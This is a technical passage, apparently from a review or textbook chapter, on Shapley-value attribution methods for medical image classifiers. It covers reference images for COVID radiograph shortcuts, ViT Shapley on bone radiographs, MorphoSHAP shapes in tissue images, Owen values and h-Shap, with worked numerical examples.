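A classifier may not use every difference between two datasets, so DeGrave and colleagues ran their classifiers on the converted images. Measured against the original labels, the area under the curve fell from above 0.99 to 0.14 or less, meaning the classifiers ranked most pairs of positive and negative images in the wrong order. The generators had evidently changed most of what the classifiers relied on. Because the generators changed lungs and markers together, the test can't show how much each contributed.

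DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because about half of it disappeared at other hospitals and part of the rest could come from shortcuts that work in both datasets. Similar networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays with an area under the curve of at least 0.949, even on the other dataset. A classifier could therefore perform well at a new hospital without having learned to recognise the disease.

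### COVID-negative radiographs as references

For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues took the references from the COVID-negative images in its training data. Each map shows how pixels contribute to the difference between a radiograph's log-odds and the average for negative radiographs. This suits a search for shortcuts in positive images because the references come from a different source, so the comparison includes every difference between the sources, from marker style to posture. If the references had been other images from GitHub-COVID, many would have shared those features, which the maps might then have marked less strongly.

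Negative reference images are less suitable for explaining negative images. If the references had an average log-odds of −12, the attributions for the negative radiograph in the marker experiment would add up to only −1.86, although replacing its marker raised the log-odds by 13.85. The figures differ because the map compares the marker with what other negative images have in the same place, while the edit replaced it with a marker from a positive image.

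To test the choice of reference, DeGrave and colleagues computed maps for several radiographs twice, once with references from the US hospital and once with references from Valencia, and found the maps similar. The source hospital therefore seems to have mattered little, but both sets contained only COVID-negative radiographs, so the test doesn't cover black, blurred or COVID-positive references.

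Drawing a small reference set at random also adds noise. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, measured this for a network that recognises digits in 8 × 8 pixel images. He drew 100 training images as references, computed the SHAP values, and repeated this 1,000 times, changing only the references. The attributions varied by about 10% of their typical size, and two runs shared about 92% of their ten most important pixels on average. The figures could be larger or smaller for radiographs.

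Hentschel argues that the question should determine the reference set. To explain why an output differs from the model's average output, he selects real images whose outputs are each close to that average. To explain why a patient falls above a decision threshold, one would select images whose outputs are close to the threshold. Two reference sets can have the same base value but give different maps, because the composites are made from different reference images.

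### Black, blurred, healthy and counterfactual references

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black reference image for object recognition if the network's score for it is near zero. Erion and colleagues object that a black reference gives black pixels no credit, because their brightness doesn't differ from the reference. On a radiograph, black means air, which can indicate disease, as in a pneumothorax, where air collects between the lung and the chest wall. A black reference would hide much of that evidence. Changing the reference can also reverse the sign of an attribution, as the example with a single patch showed.

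Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, compared references on chest radiographs, brain MRI scans and manometry, which records pressure in the oesophagus. They also tested counterfactual references, which are generated images of how the same patient might look without the disease. They made these in two ways:

- A variational autoencoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers. The method adjusts this list until the classifier scores the reconstructed image as healthy.
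- A diffusion model adds noise to the image and then removes it, guided towards a healthy result. The classifier plays no part.

For each reference, Geiger and colleagues computed integrated or expected gradients and measured the share of the attribution that fell outside the area experts had marked as diseased.

| Reference | Manometry | Chest radiographs | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 85% | 92% | 65% |
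| White image | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Blurred copy of the patient's image | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| 50 random training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Average of all healthy images | 81% | 91% | 83% |
| 50 random healthy images | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| Counterfactual, diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Counterfactual, autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Using only healthy people as references gave almost the same results as using a random mixture of training images. Matching the reference to the patient with a counterfactual image, which keeps most of the patient's anatomy, helped more. Another healthy person differs from the patient in rib shape, heart size and body position, and expected gradients can assign attributions to all these differences.

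The gain was smallest on chest radiographs, where a blurred copy did slightly better than the autoencoder and, even with the best reference, 85% of the attribution fell outside the diseased area. On brain MRI, a black image did better than 50 real scans, possibly because the space around the head is already black and so receives no attribution.

Averaging all healthy images into one reference image produces a single blurred picture, and a non-linear network's output for that picture can differ from its average output over the separate images. In Hentschel's digit experiment, the output for the average image was about three times as far from the average output as the output for a random set of 100 images was.

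On chest radiographs, 97% of the difference between the patient's image and the counterfactual lay outside the diseased area. The generators evidently made many small changes there, and weighting these by the classifier's gradients removed some of them.

Like the comparison with autopsy, these scores measure a map's agreement with the disease, not with the classifier, so an accurate map of DeGrave and colleagues' classifiers would score badly. Geiger and colleagues tried to test which pixels the classifiers depended on by replacing pixels in order of importance. One of the maps they tested was the black-reference map with everything outside the diseased area deleted. Replacing the pixels that remained in it didn't quickly lower the classifier's confidence in any of the three datasets. Either the classifiers used information from elsewhere in the image or the replaced pixels disrupted their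 predictions. The test couldn't distinguish between these explanations, so Geiger and colleagues did not use it to judge the references.

Part of the counterfactuals' advantage follows from the attribution formula. Every attribution contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that the generator leaves unchanged receives exactly zero, regardless of how the classifier uses it. If a generator cleared the lungs of a COVID-positive radiograph but kept its laterality marker, the map would be confined to the lungs, and a marker that changes the log-odds by 5.63 would receive zero attribution.

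The classifier's output for the counterfactual can reveal whether the generator left in place evidence that the classifier uses. Geiger and colleagues require that output to be near neutral. If the positive radiograph has log-odds of 10 and the version with clear lungs still has log-odds of 8, the map explains only 2 of the 10, and the other 8 must come from something the generator didn't change. A map with a counterfactual reference should therefore include the log-odds of both images.

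## Bone radiographs: Shapley values for a vision transformer

Expected gradients can explain a vision transformer but only approximates Shapley values. Kernel SHAP converges to them but needs far too many runs of the model when an image has 196 patches. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, instead trained a second transformer to predict the Shapley values of the first. They called the method ViT Shapley and tested it on photographs and on MURA, a collection of about 40,000 limb radiographs labelled normal or abnormal.

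They trained a standard vision transformer on 33,071 of the radiographs and tested it on 3,197 others. They gave errors on normal radiographs extra weight in training, which shifts the log-odds by a constant, as in the pneumonia classifiers.

### One number for 256 pixels

The players are the transformer's patches, which form a 14 × 14 grid and measure 16 × 16 pixels each. If a radiograph shows 28 cm of a forearm, each patch covers 2 cm × 2 cm, far wider than most fracture lines.

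The method calculates attributions for patches, not single pixels. Copying a patch's attribution to each of its 256 pixels makes the pixel values add up to 256 times the correct total. Dividing the attribution equally among the pixels preserves the total, but the equal split is only a convention. For display, Covert and colleagues blend the colours between neighbouring patches, which makes the map look more detailed than it is.

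Even exact pixel values would not always add up to the patch's value. Suppose three pixels raise the log-odds by 6, but only when all three are present. Two of them lie in one patch and the third in another. With pixels as players, each pixel receives 2, so the two in the same patch total 4, whereas with patches as players, each patch receives 3.

Larger patches make it practical to compute exact Shapley values because they form fewer sets. The shapiq example *Explaining a Vision Transformer* divides an image into nine patches, which form 512 sets. The transformer benchmark that Fumagalli and colleagues used has 16 patches and 65,536 sets. On a radiograph, however, one of those 16 patches could contain an entire wrist joint.

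### Attention weights are not attributions

A vision transformer's attention weights can be displayed as a heat map. Some heat maps show the last layer's weights leading to the class token, the extra list of numbers from which the network computes its output. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of all layers together.

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a patch lowers the log-odds. They also measure how much of a patch's content is passed on, not how that content affects the diagnosis. *SAP-ViT* (Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, 2026) describes a transformer for medical images in which a patch's weight is easy to separate from its effect, because each patch's contribution to the logit is its weight multiplied by a score for its content. A patch with a weight of 0.9 and a score of 0.1 contributes +0.09, while a patch with a weight of 0.1 and a score of −5 contributes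 −0.5. A map of the weights would highlight the first patch, even though the second changes the logit more.

These contributions belong to patches in the last layer, where attention has already mixed content between patches. Zhang and colleagues train another network to estimate which input patches that content came from, and describe the result as approximate. They start this estimate from the patches with the largest weights, whatever their content scores, so the final map is the same for every diagnosis.

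Attention rollout also gives the same map for every class, as Barekatain and Glocker (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*. They compared Grad-CAM with a version of rollout that multiplies attention by gradients for the predicted class, using four transformers and two image sets, blood cells and breast ultrasound. They conclude that Grad-CAM was consistently better, but in their tables it won six of eight comparisons when they added the most important pixels to an empty image and only four of eight when they removed those pixels from the complete image.

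*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites a result that attention flow, another way of tracing attention through the layers, produces Shapley values. But the payoff these values divide is an amount of attention, not the classifier's output. Covert and colleagues add that attention flow treats the effects of patches as strictly additive, so it can't represent a joint effect like that of the opacity and the marker.

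### Removing patches by masking attention

Attention offers a convenient way to remove patches. Each layer computes a score for every patch and converts the scores to weights with a softmax. If the software replaces an absent patch's score with a very large negative number, that patch's weight becomes zero and the other weights still add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Removing the first patch changes the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. Doing this in every layer gives the same output as running the transformer on only the remaining patches, with their position codes unchanged.

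A CNN can't leave out part of an image, because its filters need a number at every position. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows partly covered photographs that a 50-layer CNN misclassified but vision transformers classified correctly from the uncovered patches. Researchers call such errors missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that covering unimportant regions of tumour images pushed predictions towards "healthy", even when the tumour was still visible. In a SHAP map, those regions would appear to support the tumour diagnosis.

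Measurements by Covert and colleagues suggest that leaving out patches isn't enough to avoid the bias, although *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* argues that it is. They removed random patches and compared the transformer's predictions with those for the complete image. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most removal methods changed the predictions little. With more missing, the predictions diverged under every method, including attention masking, unless the transformer had received extra training. A network trained only on complete radiographs has not been trained on inputs with 20 isolated patches, regardless of how the missing patches are replaced.

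### Fine-tuning on partial radiographs

Covert and colleagues therefore fine-tune a copy of the classifier, called the surrogate, on partial images:

1. Run the original classifier on a complete radiograph and record its probabilities.
2. Draw a random number of patches from 0 to 196, and choose that many patches at random.
3. Run the surrogate with all other patches masked.
4. Adjust the surrogate to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the original's.

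The surrogate receives only the visible patches, so its best output is the original model's average prediction over all radiographs that share those patches. This average is the conditional value function. If half of those radiographs score 0.9 and half score 0.1, the best output is 0.5.

When no patches are visible, the best output is the original classifier's average probability over the training radiographs, so that average becomes the base value. The method doesn't need a reference image, but its attributions still depend on the whole training set as a reference.

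The same fine-tuning worked about as well with black patches in place of masked attention, so most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning, not the method of removing patches.

The conditional value function makes the maps less suitable for finding shortcuts. Suppose the original classifier looks only at bone, but metal plates often accompany abnormal bone. When the bone is masked, the surrogate can use a visible plate to guess what the original would have predicted, so the plate receives a positive attribution. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, consider it an advantage that such attributions reflect the information a feature carries. But this means a non-zero attribution for a plate or a text marker doesn't prove that the classifier uses it, whereas with expected gradients it would.

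### A network that predicts attributions

ViT Shapley takes its last step from *FastSHAP*. Kernel SHAP solves a new regression for every image. Jethani and colleagues instead train one network, the explainer, to solve it for all images. The explainer receives an image x and outputs an attribution φᵢ(x) for every patch. Its training loss is the average, over many images and sets of patches S, of

( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x) )², where the sum runs over the patches i in S.

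Here v(S) is the surrogate's probability when only the patches in S are present. The software samples each set S with probability proportional to its Kernel SHAP weight, so the attributions that minimise the loss are the Shapley values, and training doesn't require any correct maps in advance.

The explainer must also satisfy local accuracy:

Σ φᵢ(x) = v(all patches) − v(∅).

To make the attributions add up to the correct total, the software divides any gap equally among the patches. If the raw attributions add up to 0.400 and the correct total is 0.596, each of the 196 patches receives an extra 0.001. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction brings the estimates closer to the Shapley values overall, but it can give a faint colour to a patch whose raw attribution was zero.

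For MURA, Covert and colleagues started the explainer from the surrogate's weights and trained it for 100 passes through the data, with 32 sets of patches per radiograph in each pass. Training used about 106 million partial radiographs and took roughly 60 hours on two graphics cards. The trained explainer takes about 10 milliseconds per radiograph.

They also prove a bound on its error. On average, the distance between the predicted and exact attributions is at most

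√( 2 × H × (loss − lowest possible loss) ),

where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/195, or about 5.85. In words, an explainer whose loss approaches the lowest possible value must also approach the Shapley values.

Joint effects usually keep the lowest possible loss above zero. For the radiograph with three regions, this minimum is 0.67. For a real radiograph the minimum is unknown, so the bound can't serve as an error bar. The bound is also loose, because a loss 0.01 above the minimum would allow a distance of 0.34, equivalent to an error of 0.024 in every patch, whereas a total of 0.6 spread over 196 patches averages only 0.003. The bound justifies the choice of loss, but the accuracy of the maps has to be measured.

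### Results on MURA

Covert and colleagues compared ViT Shapley with ten other methods on 1,000 radiographs that the classifier had labelled abnormal. Insertion is the average probability of "abnormal" as the software adds patches to an empty image, starting with the most important. Deletion is the average as it removes them in the same order, so lower is better. Faithfulness is the correlation between the total attribution of a random set of patches and the fall in probability when the software removes that set.

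| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.971 | 0.307 | 0.707 |
| RISE (average output over random masks) | 0.957 | 0.573 | 0.618 |
| Leave-one-out (removal of one patch at a time) | 0.926 | 0.694 | 0.308 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.900 | 0.551 | 0.646 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.899 | 0.681 | 0.631 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.897 | 0.796 | 0.201 |
| Plain gradients | 0.890 | 0.537 | 0.629 |
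| Attention in the last layer | 0.890 | 0.592 | 0.635 |
| Attention rollout | 0.845 | 0.692 | 0.618 |
| Random order | 0.849 | 0.847 | – |

ViT Shapley had the best score on every measure. Its lead is large for deletion but small for insertion, where even a random order reaches 0.849. Attention rollout did no better than a random order at insertion.

The faithfulness scores are harder to interpret. Removing more patches from an abnormal radiograph usually lowers the probability of "abnormal", so a map with the same positive number in every patch would also have a positive correlation. This probably explains why so many different methods scored between 0.61 and 0.65.

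A test on radiographs that the classifier labelled normal is more informative. Removing patches from these images tends to raise the probability of "abnormal" towards its average, so a useful map needs negative attributions. ViT Shapley's faithfulness was 0.642. The methods that had scored between 0.61 and 0.65 now scored between −0.45 and −0.48. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out, which do produce negative attributions, scored only 0.10 and 0.27.

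### What Kernel SHAP costs on a transformer

To measure the explainer's accuracy directly, Covert and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP until its estimates converged. Computing time limited them to 100 images, all everyday photographs from the ImageNette dataset. Kernel SHAP needed about 120,000 runs of the classifier per photograph to match ViT Shapley's accuracy, or about 40,000 when it paired each set of patches with its complement. Even with pairing, full convergence took between 30 minutes and two hours per photograph.

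The figure of 120,000 reflects how slow Kernel SHAP is more than how accurate ViT Shapley is. The explainer's attributions correlated with the converged ones at just under 0.8 for the correct class and just under 0.7 for other classes. A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation between patches unexplained. The converged values also did better at deletion, scoring 0.589 against the explainer's 0.691. There is no such comparison for MURA, so the error on bone radiographs could be larger or smaller.

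Whether training an explainer is worthwhile depends on how many maps are needed. Training used 106 million partial radiographs, enough for about 900 Kernel SHAP maps at 120,000 runs each, or 2,600 at 40,000. This comparison is rough because a training step takes more compute than a run. Training would soon save compute for a hospital that explains every radiograph, but not for a researcher with 50 images.

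### Explaining a copy of the classifier

The attributions add up to the surrogate's output, not the original's. If the original gives a radiograph a probability of 0.95 and the surrogate gives it 0.90, no part of the map accounts for the missing 0.05. Publishing both outputs would reveal such a gap, but not whether the two networks rely on the same patches.

*Gnothi Seauton* (2024) compares this to the ship of Theseus, which was replaced plank by plank, and asks whether a map of a fine-tuned network still explains the original. Its method, AutoGnothi, leaves the original network's weights unchanged and trains a small side network that uses the original's internal activations. On MURA, this cut the explainer's trainable weights from 105 million to 8 million, with almost the same insertion and deletion scores. However, AutoGnothi still uses a trained surrogate, now a side network, to predict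 the outputs for partial images, so the Shapley values are based on the surrogate's outputs rather than those of the classifier that makes the diagnosis.

The paper also reports a rerun of ViT Shapley on MURA with its own classifier. The insertion score was 0.932 and the deletion score was 0.420, compared with 0.971 and 0.307 in the original study. Scores from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same method and dataset.

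A developer can avoid the problem by training the classifier on partial images from the start, so it needs no surrogate. Covert and colleagues tried this on ImageNette, and ViT Shapley again had the best scores. This training isn't an option for a classifier already in use.

### Tests that favour the method

The tests on MURA remove patches by masking attention in the fine-tuned surrogate, the same method used in ViT Shapley's training. RISE and leave-one-out computed their attributions by blackening patches, so they were tested with a kind of removal they were not designed for. The faithfulness test is especially close to ViT Shapley's training loss, since both compare sums of attributions with outputs for random sets of patches.

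Covert and colleagues addressed part of this problem on ImageNette. They removed the patches each method ranked most important and measured accuracy with a separate network that they had trained on partial images. ViT Shapley still did best. When they instead trained new classifiers on images without those patches, accuracy fell further for several other methods than for ViT Shapley, probably because the removed patches formed the outline of the object, which the new classifiers could recognise. When the researchers withheld the position codes, ViT Shapley again did best when few patches were removed.

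*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), a later study with a different setup, was less favourable to ViT Shapley. It blackened patches one at a time, from most to least important and in the opposite order, and scored each method by the difference between the two curves. ViT Shapley scored only 0.294 on ImageNette, and the study left it out of its main table. The other methods scored between 0.27 and 0.38 on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, so the figures don't establish a ranking. They do show that a good score under one kind of removal doesn't guarantee a good score under another.

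### From probability to log-odds

ViT Shapley explains the probability of "abnormal". Explaining the log-odds requires a different value function, which converts the surrogate's probability for each set of patches to log-odds. The definition in *FastSHAP* already allows this conversion. The conversion can change the signs and rankings of the Shapley values, as it did for regions X and Y, and it can also change the relative strength of two maps.

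| | Probability | Sum of attributions, probability | Sum of attributions, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 0.40 | – | – |
| Radiograph 1 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 4.30 |
| Radiograph 2 | 0.9998 | 0.60 | 8.92 |

In this invented example, the two radiographs have almost the same total in probability, but in log-odds the second total is twice the first.

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which makes the explainer harder to train. If it predicts 0.9999 for a set of patches whose probability is 0.999999, the error in log-odds is 4.6, and its square is 21. Predicting 0.6 for a set whose probability is 0.5 gives an error of 0.41 and a square of 0.16. The loss would therefore depend mostly on differences between extremely confident predictions, which rarely matter to a doctor.

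The surrogate is least reliable for these predictions because its training compares probabilities. The KL divergence between 0.999999 and 0.9999 is only about 0.0001, some 200 times smaller than that between 0.5 and 0.6. The surrogate could therefore closely match the original model's probabilities and still miss its log-odds by several units, in which case the map would add up to the surrogate's log-odds but not to the original's.

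The surrogate also outputs an average probability, and the log-odds of that average generally differ from the average log-odds, as with base values. Training the surrogate to match the original model's log-odds using a squared-error loss would make it output the average log-odds and would also penalise errors that the KL divergence misses.

Two details of the software would also need to change. The first is the function that Covert and colleagues used to stabilise training, which keeps the explainer's raw outputs between −1 and 1. That range covers every possible attribution of a probability, but an attribution in log-odds can fall outside it, at +3 for example. The second is how the log-odds are computed. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many developers use to save memory, a probability of 0.9999 rounds to 1 and its log-odds become infinite. Computing the log-odds from the network's logits avoids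 this. Limiting probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 would keep the log-odds within ±6.9, but the map would then explain the limited output.

### Later estimators for transformers

More recently, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stochastic Amortization* that explainers can be trained with less computation by learning from rough Shapley estimates, each based on few runs of the classifier. Random errors in the estimates slow training but cancel out over many images, while systematic errors cause the explainer to learn the wrong values.

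*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) combines the classifier and the explainer in one network, which predicts the Shapley values first and adds them up to get its prediction. The paper reports more accurate explanations than *FastSHAP*'s on both images and tabular data. However, the method can't explain a classifier that already exists.

Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, add attribution maps to existing classifiers. They train one transformer to classify photographs and another to classify them and output a map, then subtract the first network's weights from the second's. Adding the difference to a transformer trained for another task lets it output maps too, and this worked on ten datasets. But the training rescales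 each map to an average of zero, so the network learns which patches matter more than others but not whether an attribution is positive or negative. Its maps don't satisfy local accuracy and can't be read in log-odds.

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang et al., 2026) extends learned explainers to models that answer questions about images. The method masks attention in the original model without fine-tuning it, so it explains the model itself but again relies on the model's behaviour with partial images. The explainer takes 0.13 seconds per image, compared with 23 seconds for Kernel SHAP with 1,500 runs. A summary score calculated from its attributions correlated at about 0.99 with the same score from Kernel SHAP, though this doesn't show how accurate the attributions are for individual patches. Unlike a diagnostic value function, the one used here measures how close the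 answer is to the one the model would give without the image, so red marks whatever moves the model towards that answer.

Sampling methods have improved too, but their tests on transformers use few players. The benchmarks in *ShapleyOG* (2026) and by Fumagalli and colleagues both divide images into 16 patches so that researchers can calculate the exact Shapley values for comparison. With 196 patches, the only reference available for comparison is a long run of Kernel SHAP.

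## Tissue images: regions and shapes in place of pixels

The patches of a vision transformer form a fixed grid, which can cut a cell in half or put two cells in one patch. For microscope images of tissue, researchers often prefer players that follow visible structures. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) describe SHAP attributions for cells, glands and tissue regions in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, and note that the faithfulness of these attributions depends on how researchers define the features.

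*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) derives its players from the image's brightness pattern. The paper tests the method on two CNNs, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Four of its five datasets cover photographs, birds, galaxies and satellite images. The fifth, TissueMNIST, contains small tissue images in eight classes. MorphoSHAP explains the logit of one class, not its log-odds.

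### From grey levels to nested shapes

MorphoSHAP works as follows:

1. Choose a brightness threshold, and collect the pixels darker than it and, separately, the pixels at least as bright. Repeat this for every grey level.
2. Split each collection into connected areas and fill any holes in them. Each filled area is a shape.
3. Sort the shapes by area, and discard any that overlaps the shapes already kept by more than 50%.
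4. Label each remaining shape by size and geometry, for example as a small circle.
5. Estimate the Shapley values of the shapes with Kernel SHAP, using up to 1,024 combinations of shapes.

Suppose a cell has a brightness of 120, its nucleus 60 and its surroundings 200. The pixels darker than 100 form the nucleus, and those darker than 150 form the whole cell. Any two shapes found this way are either separate or nested, so they form a hierarchy called the Tree of Shapes.

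The filter in step 3 determines which shapes become players. Prabhakaran and colleagues don't specify whether it sorts the shapes from largest to smallest or the reverse. If the filter started with the largest and measured overlap as a share of the smaller shape, it would discard every nested shape. The eight size classes seem to affect extraction, although the paper describes them as labels that don't. In its tests, using four classes instead of eight lowered the insertion score on a sample of photographs and satellite images from 0.875 to 0.737.

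The software can use the labels to describe a map in words, such as "a large elongated structure". The labels describe only geometry, so a circle in tissue could be a nucleus, a small vessel or an air bubble. On traffic signs, whose true shapes are known, the method found and correctly named 74% of the shapes.

### Grey shapes on an unchanged background

MorphoSHAP removes a shape by filling it with mid-grey. A pixel keeps its original value if at least one shape containing it is present, and pixels outside every shape never change.

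The base value is therefore the logit for an image with grey shapes on the original background. Evidence in the background is part of this base value and receives no attribution. If no shape has a positive value, the software reports that the background primarily supports the prediction, although it never removes the background to measure its effect. This could matter for tissue, where fine texture may fall outside the extracted shapes. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when a prediction depends on texture.

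Innani and colleagues warn that covering part of a tissue slide with a solid colour, such as grey, creates artefacts that distort the attributions. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' tests on photographs and satellite images, insertion scores ranged from 0.786 with a black fill to 0.882 with the image's average colour. They did not repeat this comparison on tissue.

### Painting shape values onto pixels

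To draw a heat map, MorphoSHAP gives each pixel the sum of the values of the shapes that contain it. In an invented example, a nucleus lies inside a cell, and the logit is 0 when both shapes are grey, 2 when only the nucleus is present, and 3 when the cell is present. Adding the nucleus to the cell does not change the logit, because the cell already includes the nucleus's pixels.

The nucleus contributes 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1. The cell contributes 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is 2. The map gives pixels in the nucleus 1 + 2 = 3 and pixels in the rest of the cell 2.

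These numbers aren't the pixels' own Shapley values, and, like patch values copied to pixels, they don't add up to the change in the logit. A pixel can also look important just because many shapes with positive values surround it. To check local accuracy, a reader needs the list of shape values, which do add up to 3.

The attributions change if the nucleus and the rest of the cell are treated as separate players. If the rest of the cell raises the logit by 1 on its own, the nucleus receives 2 and the rest of the cell receives 1. The nucleus therefore receives twice as much as in the nested game, although the classifier, the image and the grey fill are the same.

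### Superpixels and Owen values

Earlier methods mostly used regions that don't overlap, such as superpixels. A superpixel is a group of neighbouring pixels, usually of similar colour, that counts as one player. LIME and many Kernel SHAP maps fix the superpixels before running the classifier. If one superpixel covers both tumour and healthy tissue, both get the same colour on the map, however many times the software runs the classifier. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and favours regions that the software can keep dividing.

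SHAP's partition explainer, the library's default for images, groups pixels into rectangles. It halves the image along its longer side, then keeps halving each piece until it reaches single pixels or its limit on classifier runs. It estimates Owen values, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977 for players who belong to groups. Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, calls these Winter values when the groups are nested in several levels.

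An Owen value averages over fewer orders than a Shapley value. Once one member of a group has arrived, the rest of the group must arrive before anyone else. Rashid and colleagues write the rule for a region T that splits into T₁ and T₂, where player i is in T₁ and Q is the set of regions already present:

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁).

The value of T₁ is the average of its marginal contributions when added before and after T₂. When a region can't be split further, its pixels share its marginal contribution equally.

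Suppose a square tissue image is divided into four quarters, A (top left), B (top right), C (bottom left) and D (bottom right). The log-odds of cancer are −4 with no quarter present. A, B and C each contain part of a gland, and the log-odds rise by 6 only when all three are present. Adding D always lowers the log-odds by 1. The complete image has log-odds of 1, so the attributions must add up to 1 − (−4) = 5.

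| Quarter | Shapley value | Owen value, top and bottom halves | Owen value, left and right halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| B | +2 | +1.5 | +3 |
| C | +2 | +3 | +1.5 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Whichever part of the gland is added last gets the whole 6. Across all 24 orders, A, B and C are each last equally often, so each gets an average of 2. If the regions in the top half must be added together, and likewise those in the bottom half, only eight orders remain. C is the last part of the gland in the four orders where the top half comes first, and A and B are each last in two of the others. C therefore gets an average of 3, and A and B get 1.5 each.

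The tree changes the result only when three or more regions act jointly, because two regions always share their joint effect equally, even if they are in different halves. But a tissue classifier may well respond to arrangements of many cells. Tissue sections usually have no natural orientation, yet rotating a square image by 90 degrees can replace the second tree with the first and change the map, even if the classifier's outputs stay the same.

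### A region's value and the sum of its parts

A region's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its parts' values, as with the patches of a bone radiograph and their pixels. When the two halves are the players, the top half has a value of 3, while the Shapley values of A and B add up to 4. Adding up the pixel attributions inside a gland therefore does not generally give the value the gland would have as a single player.

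Owen values avoid this mismatch within one tree. With top and bottom halves, the values of A and B add up to 3, the value of the top half, and those of C and D add up to 2, the value of the bottom half. Further splitting redistributes credit within a region but never changes the region's total. This doesn't hold for regions that cut across the tree, such as A and C, which together get 4.5 with the first tree and 3 with the second.

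### How the budget limits detail

According to SHAP's *Exact explainer*, computing exact Owen values for M regions on a balanced tree takes a number of runs roughly proportional to M², while Shapley values need 2^M runs. By Rashid and colleagues' recurrence, splitting every region through d levels takes 2(4^d − 1)/3 runs, plus those for the empty and complete images. The formula gives 10 runs for the four quarters, about 44,000 for 256 regions, and more than a billion for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image.

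SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer* recommends 300 to 500 runs of the model. This is enough to divide an image evenly into 16 regions, which takes 170 runs, but not into 32, which takes 682. On a 224 × 224 image, the 16 regions would each measure 56 × 56 pixels. The explainer therefore divides the image unevenly. According to Rashid and colleagues, it splits the region with the largest total attribution first, so the map has small rectangles where the attribution is strong and large ones elsewhere.

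When the budget runs out, the pixels in each unsplit region share its credit equally. SHAP's *Partition explainer* describes this as reasonable for images, where credit for a connected area makes sense. But equal sharing can give part of a region the wrong sign. If the software stops after comparing the top and bottom halves of the tissue image, C and D split the bottom half's value of +2 and receive +1 each. D is then shown in red, although it lowers the log-odds in every order. With the full 10 runs, D gets −1 and is shown in blue.

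A large colourless rectangle may also contain strong effects that cancel. If one part of a region contributes +3 and another −3, their total is zero, so the software is unlikely to split the region.

### Blurring and inpainting

The partition explainer has to fill the regions it removes from an image. SHAP can fill them with a fixed value, a blurred copy of the image, or either of two kinds of inpainting, which extend the surrounding pixels into the gap.

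Each rule removes different information. Blurring a cluster of dark purple nuclei erases their outlines but leaves the area purple, so the output of a classifier that relies on colour may hardly change, and the cluster would receive little credit. Inpainting fills a gap based on what surrounds it, so the content that replaces an absent region changes with the set of players present. If half of a gland is present, the software may extend its edge into the missing half and restore some of the evidence it was meant to remove.

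A fully masked image isn't necessarily neutral either. In SHAP's example with photographs and inpainting, the network gives one of its 1,000 classes a base value, its output for the fully masked image, of 0.20, compared with 0.001 if probability were split equally. The example explains probabilities, so to get a map in log-odds, users have to pass the explainer a function that returns log-odds.

### Quadrants for blood smears

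*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) introduces h-Shap, a faster search. It divides the image into four quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values with 16 classifier runs. It then keeps only the quadrants whose values exceed a threshold and divides them in the same way, until they reach a minimum size. Following one quadrant at each of four levels takes 64 runs and narrows the search to 1/256 of the image.

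The method assumes that an image is positive if at least one part of it is positive. This suits one of the tests, detecting a stage of the malaria parasite in blood smears of 1,200 × 1,600 pixels, because one infected cell is enough to make a smear positive. The network in that test was over 99% accurate. Under the assumption, all positive parts have equal Shapley values, so two infected cells each receive half the credit, and ten each receive a tenth.

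The final h-Shap map assigns the same positive value to every region that remains after the search and zero to everything else, so it can't show evidence against a diagnosis or whether one cell mattered more than another.

The assumption fails when a region is smaller than the structure the classifier recognises. Teneggi and colleagues found that their map of a malaria smear failed with regions of 5 × 5 pixels, because the network couldn't detect the infection from a small piece of a cell. In the tissue image with four quarters, for example, h-Shap would find +2 each for A, B and C at the first level. But when it divides A, it replaces the rest of the image with the reference. Without B and C, nothing in A changes the log-odds, so h-Shap discards all of it. The same happens to B and C, and the final map is empty.

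### Trees that follow the image

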